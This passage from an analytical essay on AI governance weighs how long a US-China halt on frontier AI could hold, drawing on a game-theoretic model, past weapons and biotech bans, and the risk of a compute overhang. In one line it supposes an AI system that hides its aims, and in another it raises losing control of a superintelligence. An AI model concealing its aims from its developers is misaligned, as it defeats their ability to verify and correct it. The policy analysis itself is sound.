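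This creates a problem for negotiators, because the weaker country may refuse a deal that keeps it weaker. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Gan's game partly supports this. If both governments expect the leader to end up with 60 per cent of the control in an open race, the follower gains less by cooperating, and the agreement lasts only 2.9 months. An indefinite halt on capabilities would keep China in second place, but a deal that let it catch up would make the two countries nearly equal, and agreements between near-equal rivals are the shortest.

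### How far to trust the 19 months

The 18.9-month figure is illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. The result depends heavily on how dangerous governments think it is to race alone. The baseline puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if one country cheats and the other stays paused. At 30 per cent, with nothing else changed, ξ falls to 0.125 and the countries need a window of only 2.3 months. An agreement with no planned end would then last nearly four years. Above 34 per cent, a country does worse by cheating than by cooperating even if nobody ever notices, and the game becomes the stag hunt that Carlsmith describes. Convincing governments of the danger could therefore do more to sustain an agreement than halving the cost of inspections.

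Fear of a race can also weaken deterrence. Gan's simulations give much more extreme risks than the payoff table, with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 2.3 per cent if both keep a 36-month pause. At those odds, if the leading country discovered a secret project, it would rather stay paused than join a race that would probably end in catastrophe. The trailing country would know this, so monitoring could not deter it from starting such a project. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat of joining it credible, and the agreement works from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

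A more troubling result is that deterrence requires so little monitoring. At the start of the pause, a 32 per cent chance that inspectors will catch a cheat in time is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as the model assumes. But a government that cheated anyway, through miscalculation or because it didn't believe in the danger, would have a 68 per cent chance of succeeding.

Making such a breakout unlikely to succeed would cost far more than deterring it. To keep its chance of success below 10 per cent, the countries would need m = ln 10 / 12, or 0.19, even at the start, which is about three and a half times the most they would pay. Even if they paid that maximum on the first day, a breakout would still succeed about half the time. The 19 months therefore measures only how long governments would find it worthwhile to comply, and the world would not be safe during that time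 from one that didn't.

Other assumptions make the agreement look too fragile. Gan assumes the follower can secretly use its whole national programme, including every new chip it installs. Under Plan A, new chips would go straight to inspected sites, and a secret project would have only the chips its government had hidden at the start. With 1.5 per cent of the follower's compute and no growth, the same equations give a catch-up time of about 33 months, whenever the project begins. Even this may be too short, because in the equations a tiny project learns from the leader as quickly as a large one.

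In the model, being overtaken also counts as a defeat, though it might not be one. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader stayed paused for the full 36 months, the follower would pass the leader's frozen level. But the leader would still be the first to surpass human scientists, at month 39.6, because it does research much faster once it restarts. A temporary lead matters only if the follower can do something decisive with it. But in a halt with no restart date, a leader who never discovered the cheating would never restart, so the follower would have all the time it needed.

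Even a short agreement could greatly reduce the chance of catastrophe. In the simulations, a mutual pause of one year lowers it from 80 to 27 per cent, two years to 7 per cent, three years to 2.3 per cent and four years to 1.5 per cent, so most of the reduction comes from the first year. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes developing its AI, perhaps because that country can then protect everyone. If the second country's programme stays dangerous until it is finished too, the chance of catastrophe after a two-year pause is 79 per cent.

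### An agreement with no end date

If compute keeps growing at the assumed rate, the response window shrinks towards zero. Extending Gan's equations beyond the published example gives a catch-up time of about three and a half months after three years, two months after four, just over one month after five and about a day after ten. By then the follower would have so much computing power that diffusion would hardly matter, and the catch-up time would halve each year.

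The monitoring needed would double each year as the window halved. Inspections might also get cheaper, especially if AI systems did much of the work, but that would help only for a while. If the leader needs a month to restart its programme, soon after the fifth year it would respond too late even if it discovered the secret project on the first day.

Making the halt safer wouldn't solve the problem either. If safety research removed all risk of catastrophe while both countries were paused, cooperation would be worth 2.8 and the countries would need a window of 3.0 months. The follower's catch-up time would fall below 3.0 months at about month 40.

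Gan's proof that the window shrinks to zero requires the follower's research capacity to keep growing with compute. If compute stops growing when the pause begins, the catch-up time stays at about 15 months. The countries could then deter cheating indefinitely, as long as their other costs and benefits didn't change. If compute stopped growing a year after the pause began, the window would still be about ten months.

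Between these extremes, how long the agreement lasts depends on how fast compute grows. The estimates below use the baseline values for the follower's initial research speed and all payoffs, and assume no planned restart.

| Follower's compute doubles every | Catch-up time at the start | Agreement can last |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 1.6 years |
| 1.7 years | 14 months | about 6 years |
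| 10 years | 15 months | about 38 years |
| Never | 15 months | no limit from this cause |

The second row shows the growth a follower would get by spending a fixed sum on all-new chips as prices fell at their recent rate. Slowing growth to that pace makes the agreement last almost four times as long, but it would still be far from permanent. Any steady growth eventually ends the agreement, but at one doubling a decade, a change of government or a war would probably end it first.

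The freeze would have to cover algorithms as well as chips. Gan leaves algorithms out of the model by assuming that capability research stops completely in complying countries. If some research continued illegally, or legal research produced useful methods, the window would shrink even with a fixed number of chips.

Plan A is poorly suited to an indefinite halt because it gets most of its progress from adding computing power while holding back better algorithms. One participant in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would instead heavily restrict the supply of chips and let some algorithmic progress continue, and guesses that this could gain 15 to 30 years. Another asks what would keep the deal stable once somebody discovered a method that needed few chips. The American and Chinese governments could then each run many superintelligent systems without the other knowing.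 For the deal to last, both would have to be too afraid of the technology to use it even in secret, which is much harder to achieve than willingness to sign an agreement that inspectors can check.

An indefinite halt also needs a punishment for cheating that doesn't end the halt. In Gan's game, a country that discovers a secret project restarts its own, so the halt ends even when inspectors catch the cheating. Plan A's threat to destroy data centres could stop a cheat without restarting the race, and carrying it out might take days instead of months. The threat would work only if the other country knew where the secret project was and was willing to attack it.

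## What past bans show about lasting restraint

Governments have maintained several bans on dangerous technologies for about fifty years, much longer than most agreements last in Gan's model. If the instability argument is right, such bans should weaken as the forbidden act gets cheaper. Nuclear weapons, biological weapons, human cloning and the editing of human embryos can be used to test this, because all four became easier while treaties, laws or customs discouraged them.

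### Uranium enrichment

The hardest part of building a nuclear weapon is making the explosive material, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp explain in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008). One way to make it is to enrich uranium, which means increasing the share of its rarer form, uranium-235. The United States first did this on a large scale by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. A gas centrifuge spins the gas at very high speed and needs far less space and electricity.

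*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that almost any country could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help. During the Second World War, the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed about 12,000 people and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and several dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and produce enough material for one bomb a year. Kemp estimates that such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

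The Oak Ridge diffusion plant cost about $500 million, or roughly $6.5 billion in 2014 money. The price of a plant fell about 325-fold over the next 69 years, or around 8 per cent a year. The cost per bomb fell by less, because Oak Ridge produced far more than one bomb's worth of uranium a year. If chips improve 1.4-fold and algorithms threefold each year, the cost of training an AI model falls 325-fold in about four years. The nuclear record is encouraging, but it covers a fall in cost that AI could repeat early in a halt.

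American officials saw long ago that gas centrifuges could help more countries build nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes a secret 1960 study by the company Union Carbide. The study estimated that an industrial country such as Sweden could produce weapons material with centrifuges in about five years, and a country such as Brazil in six and a half. A country such as Egypt would need eight years and outside help.

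Many countries learned to build centrifuges. Kemp counted 14 that did so with modest resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). But few countries went on to build nuclear weapons. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists nine nuclear-armed states. Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970, four countries have built their first bomb: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa later dismantled its weapons. Of the four, only North Korea had joined the treaty before building a bomb, and it announced its withdrawal in 2003.

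In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that most countries seem content with being able to build a bomb if they need one, and that they value their trade and alliances with countries that oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) adds that a civilian nuclear programme makes a country more capable of building a bomb but also easier to restrain, because outsiders are more likely to discover a weapons project there and the country has more to lose from sanctions. If these explanations are right, money was not what held most governments back, so cheaper enrichment made less difference than the instability argument predicts.

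Technical barriers may still have mattered for the countries that wanted weapons most. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* points out that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and relied on questionable purchases abroad. Export controls could slow such countries even when they failed to stop them.

Secret enrichment plants are difficult to find because they give off less heat than the reactors that make plutonium, and they rarely leak. In MIT News' *Explained*, Kemp says that traditional intelligence has revealed more about Iran's programme than international inspections have. Iran began work on centrifuges in the mid-1980s, but the programme stayed largely secret until 2002.

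### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme. The main new organisation, Biopreparat, posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts argued for years about whether to believe them. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, fled to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. South Africa and Iraq also ran smaller programmes in the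 1980s. The United States says that Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes, which both countries deny.

The Soviet violation had little to do with falling costs, since it began almost as soon as the treaty did and a superpower paid for it. Biological work has become much cheaper since then. The price of made-to-order DNA fell from several dollars per letter around 2000 to less than ten cents. In 2017 a Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000.

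Small groups have so far made little use of these cheaper methods. The best-known attempt came earlier, when the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s. The sect had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its biological attacks killed nobody. This supports the view that a lack of skill can hold a group back even when it has enough money. It is weaker evidence that bans can survive strong temptation, because biological weapons are unreliable and a country with nuclear weapons has little need for them.

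### Human cloning and edited embryos

Dolly the sheep, the first clone of an adult mammal, was born in 1996 after Scottish researchers made 277 attempts. In 2018 a team in Shanghai reported two cloned monkeys after implanting 79 embryos in 21 females. Companies now clone pet dogs for about $50,000, a third of the price a South Korean company first advertised in 2008.

Nobody has shown that a cloned human exists. The company Clonaid, linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence. A secretly cloned child would look like any other, though, so the absence of known cases doesn't prove that there are none. The United Nations' 2005 declaration on cloning isn't binding, and Grace notes that countries have stayed away from human cloning without explicitly coordinating. Breaking this ban would also bring little benefit.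 A government that cloned its best soldiers would wait almost two decades for recruits, and many of the pregnancies would probably fail.

Editing embryos is a closer test because the method became cheap quickly. Before 2012, a custom protein for cutting DNA at a chosen place could cost about $5,000. The gene-editing method CRISPR replaced it with a short strand of RNA that costs around $30. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born in 2019. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no other scientist is known to have produced edited children.

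A reporter had found the project in a public register of clinical trials, where the scientist had entered it himself. Several foreign researchers had heard about his plans months earlier and had not alerted the public. The scientist wanted recognition and was about to announce the births anyway, so his exposure is weak evidence about the chance of catching someone who wants to stay hidden.

### How long violators stayed hidden

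In Gan's model, the response window begins at 12 months and shrinks. The Soviet biological programme ran for about 15 years under the Biological Weapons Convention before foreign governments understood its scale, and Iran hid most of its centrifuge work for about as long. If inspectors discovered a secret AI project once every 15 years on average, the discovery rate, m, would be 0.0056 per month, less than a fifth of the rate needed on the first day in Gan's model.

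An AI halt could hold better than the Biological Weapons Convention, because the convention has no inspectors and most proposals for a halt include many. But inspectors could still miss a covert AI project. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and stayed secret for years, and an AI project could be much smaller.

### Bans that nobody remembers

Famous cases are a small and possibly misleading sample. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though many need further study. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), his essay on the project, includes the American, British and Soviet decisions to give up weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust, even after an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Governments have begun or considered between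 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, partly because cancelled weapons are less well known than the ones countries built. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, even when its developers stopped because of the risk or public pressure. The essay concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than people at the time often expected.

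Successful cheating is also hard to see, which creates the opposite bias. A historian writing in 1985 could have counted the Biological Weapons Convention among the bans that had held. Some of Maas's cases may not be restraint. Maas writes that American drivers turned away from electric cars early in the twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but weak batteries are a simpler explanation.

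Many of the other cases don't test the instability argument, because nobody was waiting for the technology to get cheaper. For example, the physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but such a bomb had no obvious use. These cases support Grace's view that technological pressure is weaker than people assume, but they are less relevant to a technology that many governments and companies want and that gets cheaper every year.

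### Whether a pause would become permanent

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) argued in 2023 that a pause might last far longer than its supporters intended. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose restrictions on advanced AI that had no fixed end date and delayed its spread by more than ten years. Governments might openly pass an indefinite ban, repeatedly extend a temporary one, or keep adding safety rules until nobody could comply.

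Barnett expected a temporary pause to continue by default because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, especially one that might hide its aims. The longer a pause lasted, the larger the jump in capability that governments would expect from the overhang when it ended, so they might keep extending the pause. People who oppose AI for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs, would also defend the pause once it existed.

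His main example is Germany. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, the German government put its plan to keep reactors running longer on hold for three months and took the oldest ones offline. That summer, parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three shut down in April 2023.

Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium became permanent partly because it restored a policy that many voters already wanted. Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, after decades of protest, and the government had loosened that law only a few months before the Fukushima accident. An AI pause might not have such long-standing support.

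In the United States, safety rules worked like a ban on new nuclear plants. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a reply to Barnett and others, describes how regulators made the plants too expensive to build. In 1973 the government expected nuclear power to supply 55.8 per cent of American electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. Research also slowed in other countries, where plants under construction still use reactor types from before 1970.

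Barnett thought a long AI ban would eventually require a worldwide police state, because cheaper training would otherwise let somebody break it. AI Impacts replies that ordinary institutions have held back several technologies for about 50 years without one. Innovation usually depends on a few unusual places with skilled people and investors, and when regulation crushes such a place, the work typically doesn't move abroad. This evidence is useful for judging a halt of 50 or 100 years, but much less useful for one of 1,000 years. AI Impacts argues that over 1,000 years, each generation would have to persuade the next that the ban was worth keeping, and that this would be no easier for a police state.

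A ban can also become both entrenched and unstable. Lawmakers might never repeal it, but falling computing costs could let a secret project grow. The defector would then advance while the countries that obeyed the ban did not.

### What brings bans to an end

Unlike Germany, Japan kept nuclear power, even though the Fukushima accident happened there. Its government planned in 2012 to phase it out by the 2030s but lost an election that December, and the next government dropped the plan. The first reactor restarted under new safety rules in August 2015. Belgium passed a law in 2003 to phase out nuclear power and repealed it in 2025, when fear of accidents had faded and voters worried more about energy security.

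Barnett sorted past moratoriums into those that governments soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. Some have since moved between the groups or had more setbacks than this sorting suggests. In 2017, American officials lifted a 2014 pause on funding research that makes viruses more dangerous, but President Trump ordered a new pause in 2025, after the Covid pandemic had revived the fear that led to the first. Barnett counted the moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1958 as lasting, but it broke down in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The treaty banning tests above ground came only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides.

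The NPT is a better example of entrenchment between rival states. According to Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the early treaty lacked effective verification, and several countries with active weapons programmes stayed out. It was due to run for only 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, after the Cold War had ended and several countries had given up their nuclear ambitions.

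That agreement is now under strain, although enrichment has been cheap for decades. SIPRI reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. In May the NPT's members failed for the third conference in a row to agree on a final document. A SIPRI researcher told DW that nuclear policy in Finland and Sweden had changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the two countries joined NATO. Kemp names Sweden among the countries that developed centrifuges without building a bomb.

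Iran is the more urgent case. In November 2026 it told the International Atomic Energy Agency that talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead while the American president was threatening to attack (Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported a parliamentary debate about leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kemp thought in 2018 that such a withdrawal was unlikely. Iran has its own reasons to blame the threats, but the case raises a problem for Plan A, which relies on threatening to destroy data centres. A government that expects an attack may stop letting inspectors see what it has.

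These changes came mainly from wars and broken trust, and cheap enrichment made them more dangerous. A country that has lost faith in its allies can turn to a weapon it already knows how to make. A ban may therefore appear to work for decades while costs fall, then collapse faster because of those lower costs once politics changes.

The rewards for breaking a ban can also grow. In 2025 an American company called Preventive raised about $30 million to study the safety of editing embryos. It said it would do the research openly and had no plans to rush to a birth. Investors may still press governments to relax the law once a safe method seems close, and a ban on AI would face such pressure from the first day.

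### How AI differs

AI already earns money at every stage of its development, unlike most technologies that governments have successfully restrained. Maas writes that countries have found it easier to give up a technology when it took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff, and yielded no profitable products along the way. Restraint was also easier when one institution controlled the work or the public disliked the technology. Maas finds these conditions absent or weaker in AI.

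AI Impacts answers that politicians don't know that advanced AI would make their countries rich. They have only heard the claim, and people have made similar promises about many technologies. This reply is weaker now than it was in 2023 because far more people have seen what AI can do. But a leader could still believe in the economic promise and fear the danger more.

AI is also easier to copy. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from a Dutch plant in the 1970s, but Pakistan then needed years and a network of foreign suppliers to build a working plant from them. A thief could use a stolen AI model almost immediately. AI Impacts accepts that stopping the spread of an existing technology is much harder than preventing its invention. The successes of past bans are therefore more relevant to a halt that begins before anyone has built a dangerous model.

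Some features of AI make a ban easier to enforce, especially the small number of advanced chipmakers and the large data centres that frontier training still needs. A ban on gene editing has no comparable chokepoint, because thousands of ordinary laboratories own the equipment.

The largest difference between past bans and a halt on advanced AI may be how much damage one violation does. He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment put three children at risk, but it gave other scientists no reason to follow him. North Korea's bomb made the world more dangerous, but the restraint of some 180 other countries was still worthwhile. If whoever first builds superintelligence could use it to take over the world, or could lose control of it, a single violation would defeat the purpose of a halt.

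Judged by this standard, the nuclear record looks much worse. Four countries have built their first bomb in the 56 years since the NPT took effect, or one every 14 years. If countries broke an AI halt at the same constant rate, it would have about a 49 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 3 per cent chance of lasting fifty. But three of the four had never joined the treaty when they built their weapons. If every capable country joined a halt and broke it only as often as NPT members have built a first bomb, once in 56 years, the chance of it lasting fifty years would be about 41 per cent. That figure is based on a single event, and enrichment got cheaper far more slowly than AI training has.

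## What happens when a halt breaks down

If a halt failed after many years, developers would have cheaper chips and better methods than when it began. They might then make years' worth of normal AI progress within months. This stored-up progress is called the overhang, and some opponents of a halt think it would make the restart more dangerous than uninterrupted development.

A compute overhang builds up when chips get cheaper or accumulate while nobody is allowed to use them for larger training runs. An algorithmic overhang builds up when researchers find better methods that nobody is allowed to use in a frontier model. Developers need time to exploit a compute overhang because they have to buy chips, install them and supply them with power, but they can copy a better method in minutes. Because methods are so easy to copy, they can also spread while the restriction is still in force. *Analysis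 of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that somebody could leak or steal unused methods, which would speed up other developers.

A cap on the size of training runs would prevent neither kind, because chips would keep getting cheaper and, as Barnett found, many new methods take little compute to develop.

### How large the jump could be

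Suppose a halt lasts ten years and price-performance rises 1.4-fold a year. The same money then buys 1.4^10, or about 29 times, as much computing. Gains from algorithms multiply this:

jump in effective compute = (1.4 × a)^10

Here *a* is the factor by which algorithms become more efficient each year. If a ban holds *a* down to 1.3, algorithms become about 14 times as efficient over the decade, which is within the range estimated earlier for a freeze on research compute, and the total jump is about 400-fold. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the total jump is about 1.7 million-fold.

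| Yearly gain from algorithms during the halt | Jump in effective compute for the same money | New cost of a $10 billion run | Equivalent progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29-fold | $346 million | 1.2 years |
| 1.3-fold | 400-fold | $25 million | 2.2 years |
| 3-fold | 1.7 million-fold | $5,900 | 5.3 years |

The last column shows how long developers would have needed for the same gain before the halt. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, leading companies might still increase training compute fivefold a year for another year or two. With algorithms also improving threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Most of the growth in training compute comes from companies spending more, and that growth doesn't accumulate during a halt. So even if developers used the whole overhang on the first day, they would be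 between about five and nine years behind where ten years at the old pace would have taken them. The true gap would be smaller, because companies couldn't have raised their spending that fast for a decade.

### Why developers could not use it all at once

These figures are upper limits on how much compute could suddenly jump on a fixed budget. New data centres take time to build, and larger ones take longer. Epoch AI's projection adds a year of lead time for each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute, so a 29-fold increase would add about a year and a half. If every developer ordered chips at once, prices would also rise, so the same money would buy less compute than the trend suggests.

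If companies kept installing chips during the halt to run existing AI systems, some of the hardware might already be in place. A company that had used a tenth of its chips for its largest training run before the halt could do a run ten times as large by using all of them. A compute overhang is therefore much more dangerous when the chips are already in data centres than when they are only cheap to buy.

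Larger runs also need more data. If a developer increases model size and data in equal proportion, 29 times as much compute requires about 5.4 times as much data. Developers could prepare some of it in advance. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) considers a pause in which companies may use their chips only to serve customers, and warns that they might generate and store training data beforehand.

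Experience would be harder to preserve. Zach Stein-Perlman writes in *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 AI Impacts post, that a developer would do better at a training run of 10^28 FLOP if it had completed one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. After ten years without large runs, many of the engineers who knew how to manage them would have left. Researchers would have tested their new methods only on small models, and would have to find out which ones still worked on large ones.

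The limits are based on budgets staying the same, but a government that feared losing a race might spend ten times as much as any company had spent before the halt. It could then exceed the figures in the table, though it would still have to build the data centres.

### Whether a pause makes progress more abrupt

The overhang argument is usually made against a short pause. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, explains that a six-month pause might slow algorithmic progress slightly and hardware progress not at all. Companies would then rush to use six months of improvements, so one large jump would replace gradual progress, and developers would lose the chance to find faults in slightly weaker systems first. However, if hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms threefold, effective compute only about doubles in six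 months, so the jump would be modest. The argument is stronger against a long halt because the gains compound.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued against a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire*. Belrose assumed that the price-performance of chips would double every 2.5 years, which gives a 16-fold gain after ten years and a 256-fold gain after twenty. Existing models would also benefit, because cheaper computing would let them try more ideas and check their work before answering.

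Belrose is mainly concerned about the effect on safety research. Developers make AI safer by trial and error, correcting each model's faults and using the corrected model to help with the next one. A pause confines researchers to old models, and a sudden jump afterwards leaves less time for this work. Belrose says that safety researchers achieved little before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, because they had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on.

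Lifting the pause gradually would reduce the jump, but Belrose doubts that governments would manage it, because countries outside the pause would be catching up and political pressure to end it quickly would grow. A worldwide halt would have less of this problem, at least until someone violated it. Belrose also expects AI to improve gradually by default because each increase in compute brings smaller returns than the last. The same diminishing returns would reduce the jump after a halt, which weakens the warning about overhang.

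Stein-Perlman argues that progress after a restriction will be rapid only if the restriction ends suddenly and developers can catch up with where they would have been without it. In one simple model, they return to the old trend at once. In another, they resume at the old speed, so a ten-year halt delays everything by ten years. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where. That depends partly on how good a model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 would have been. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute was the main obstacle, and cheap chips would let developers catch up quickly.

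Stein-Perlman thinks full catch-up is unlikely because AI progress helps produce more progress. New models bring in revenue, investment, recruits and data, and they help with research. A halt interrupts all of this. But a reader of *Cruxes for overhang* suggested that developers who couldn't get more compute might look for efficient methods that they now neglect. If those methods also worked at large scale, AI could end up more capable at a given level of compute than it would have been without the restriction. Stein-Perlman doubts that companies have been neglecting such methods.

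The timing of the fast period also matters. felipecalerof expects a partial catch-up, or "snapback", after a pause and worries that it might fall in a critical window, when AI is close to dangerous and preparation is most useful. If a pause ended before this window, the window could be shorter than it would have been without a pause. felipecalerof recommends limits that stay in place throughout the window and rise gradually, which would release some of the overhang along the way.

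Even if AI development caught up completely after a halt, that alone would not make the halt harmful. Larsen and colleagues say that an overhang does net harm only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained. Suppose a ten-year halt shortens the most dangerous stage of development from two years to one. Safety researchers gain ten years and lose one, so the halt sets them back only if a year spent studying nearly dangerous systems is worth more than ten years spent on weaker ones. Belrose's view of the years before GPT-3 suggests that it could be. But researchers in a halt that began now would have far better systems to study than those available in 2019. People would also have lived through the ten years of the halt, which matters a great deal if development without a halt would have led to catastrophe after five.

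Faster progress could even lower the risk if the danger depends on how long developers spend at each level of capability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses without learning anything useful. If the pause lasts δ months and the risk of catastrophe at the laboratory's current capability is h per month, then approximately

change in total risk = δ × h − risk avoided by passing through later stages faster

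Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory spends less time at each later stage. In the worked example, the two terms are equal if the pause starts at month 12.8, and a pause that starts later raises the risk. If a halt began while AI was still nearly harmless, h would be close to zero and waiting would add little risk.

The calculation assumes that a laboratory moving twice as fast faces at most twice the risk per month. If its staff could no longer keep up with what their systems were doing, doubling the speed might more than double the monthly risk, making it more dangerous to catch up quickly than slowly. Nobody has measured how risk changes with speed, so the model can't settle the dispute.

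### Overhangs in other technologies

If overhangs were common, other technologies should have caught up rapidly after interruptions. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a December 2023 study, looked for such cases in a database of 135 technologies and in 21 detailed case studies, and found no good example. It examined several hundred graphs for a steady trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the trend. To count as an overhang, the pause had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and the later growth had to come from inputs that had improved in the meantime. The search also covered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

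The closest example is the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and, apart from a new record in 1947, didn't properly resume until a jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, and private buyers could get them more easily after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. Speeds rose very quickly for two years after the 1963 record but didn't quite reach the pre-war trend, and progress then paused again. Few people put serious money into the record, so developers of a more valuable technology might have adopted an advance like the jet engine sooner and more smoothly.

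Fibre-optic cables fit the expected pattern better, because progress paused and then returned fully to the trend. But that pause had a technical cause, since the next generation of cables needed three changes to work together. Alcohol is a more direct test of a ban. The United States prohibited it from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing it. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, although there are no good figures for production costs.

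Overhangs may be rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary stop to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced it after a conference at Asilomar in California the following year, and the rules are still tighter than before the stop. A ban can also drive away investors and skilled workers, and it can slow progress in the inputs if the banned technology was a main source of demand for them. The study concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one.

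This is useful evidence against treating an overhang as inevitable, but few of the graphs are real tests, because most of the technologies were never interrupted from outside while an important input kept improving. AI may also depend more on its inputs than those technologies did. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog suggests that most technologies advance mainly through research on the technology itself, while the bottleneck for AI may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

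The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a less comforting precedent. It stopped most battleship construction until its limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and aircraft improved greatly in the meantime. The United States had seven large aircraft carriers when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, and by 1945 it had built more than a hundred carriers, most of them small. The war explains most of this growth, so it isn't evidence that the treaty created an overhang. But it shows how quickly a state can expand production once it is afraid, and a halt on AI might well end in similar circumstances.

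### What Anthropic's delay gained

A recent decision by Anthropic shows that a narrow restriction may achieve little. In November 2026 the company postponed pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

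In Lifland's median estimate, postponing the run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research and development continues and the company will start the run with better methods. Lifland thinks this slightly understates the delay. According to a comment under StanislavKrym's post, Anthropic has also moved a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, so its measures as a whole may gain more time than postponing the run does.

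A restriction that applies to every new model gains more time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to study Amodei's proposed wait before a company may use a new model in its own research. In their forecasts, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. The delays add up over successive models, but the total remains fairly small because researchers can keep working with the best model already available to them, which is only slightly behind the newest.

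Larsen and colleagues see the same weakness in a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki suggests companies agree not to train models below a certain perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Companies would still have a reason to find better algorithms, and a company that broke the limit could quickly return to something close to the old trend. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, but would prefer to limit research on pre-training algorithms too.

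These forecasts come from models, and the predicted delays have not yet been tested in practice. They also cover only weeks or months of restraint, during which hardware hardly changes. For a long halt, they suggest that governments would gain little by stopping only large training runs. Stopping research and chip production too would keep the overhang smaller.

### Three ways a halt could end

The same overhang would have very different effects depending on who used it and how much warning everyone else had.

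| Ending | Who leads | Speed of progress | Use of safety research from the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated restart | A joint project or approved developers | As fast as governments allow | Greatest, because governments can require developers to apply it |
| Race after an agreement collapses | The states with the most usable chips and experienced staff | Probably the fastest | Partial, because rivals may skip slow or costly precautions |
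| Secret breakout | The defector, until others find out and overtake it | Limited at first by a shortage of chips | Uncertain, because no outsider can check whether the defector applies it |

### A coordinated restart

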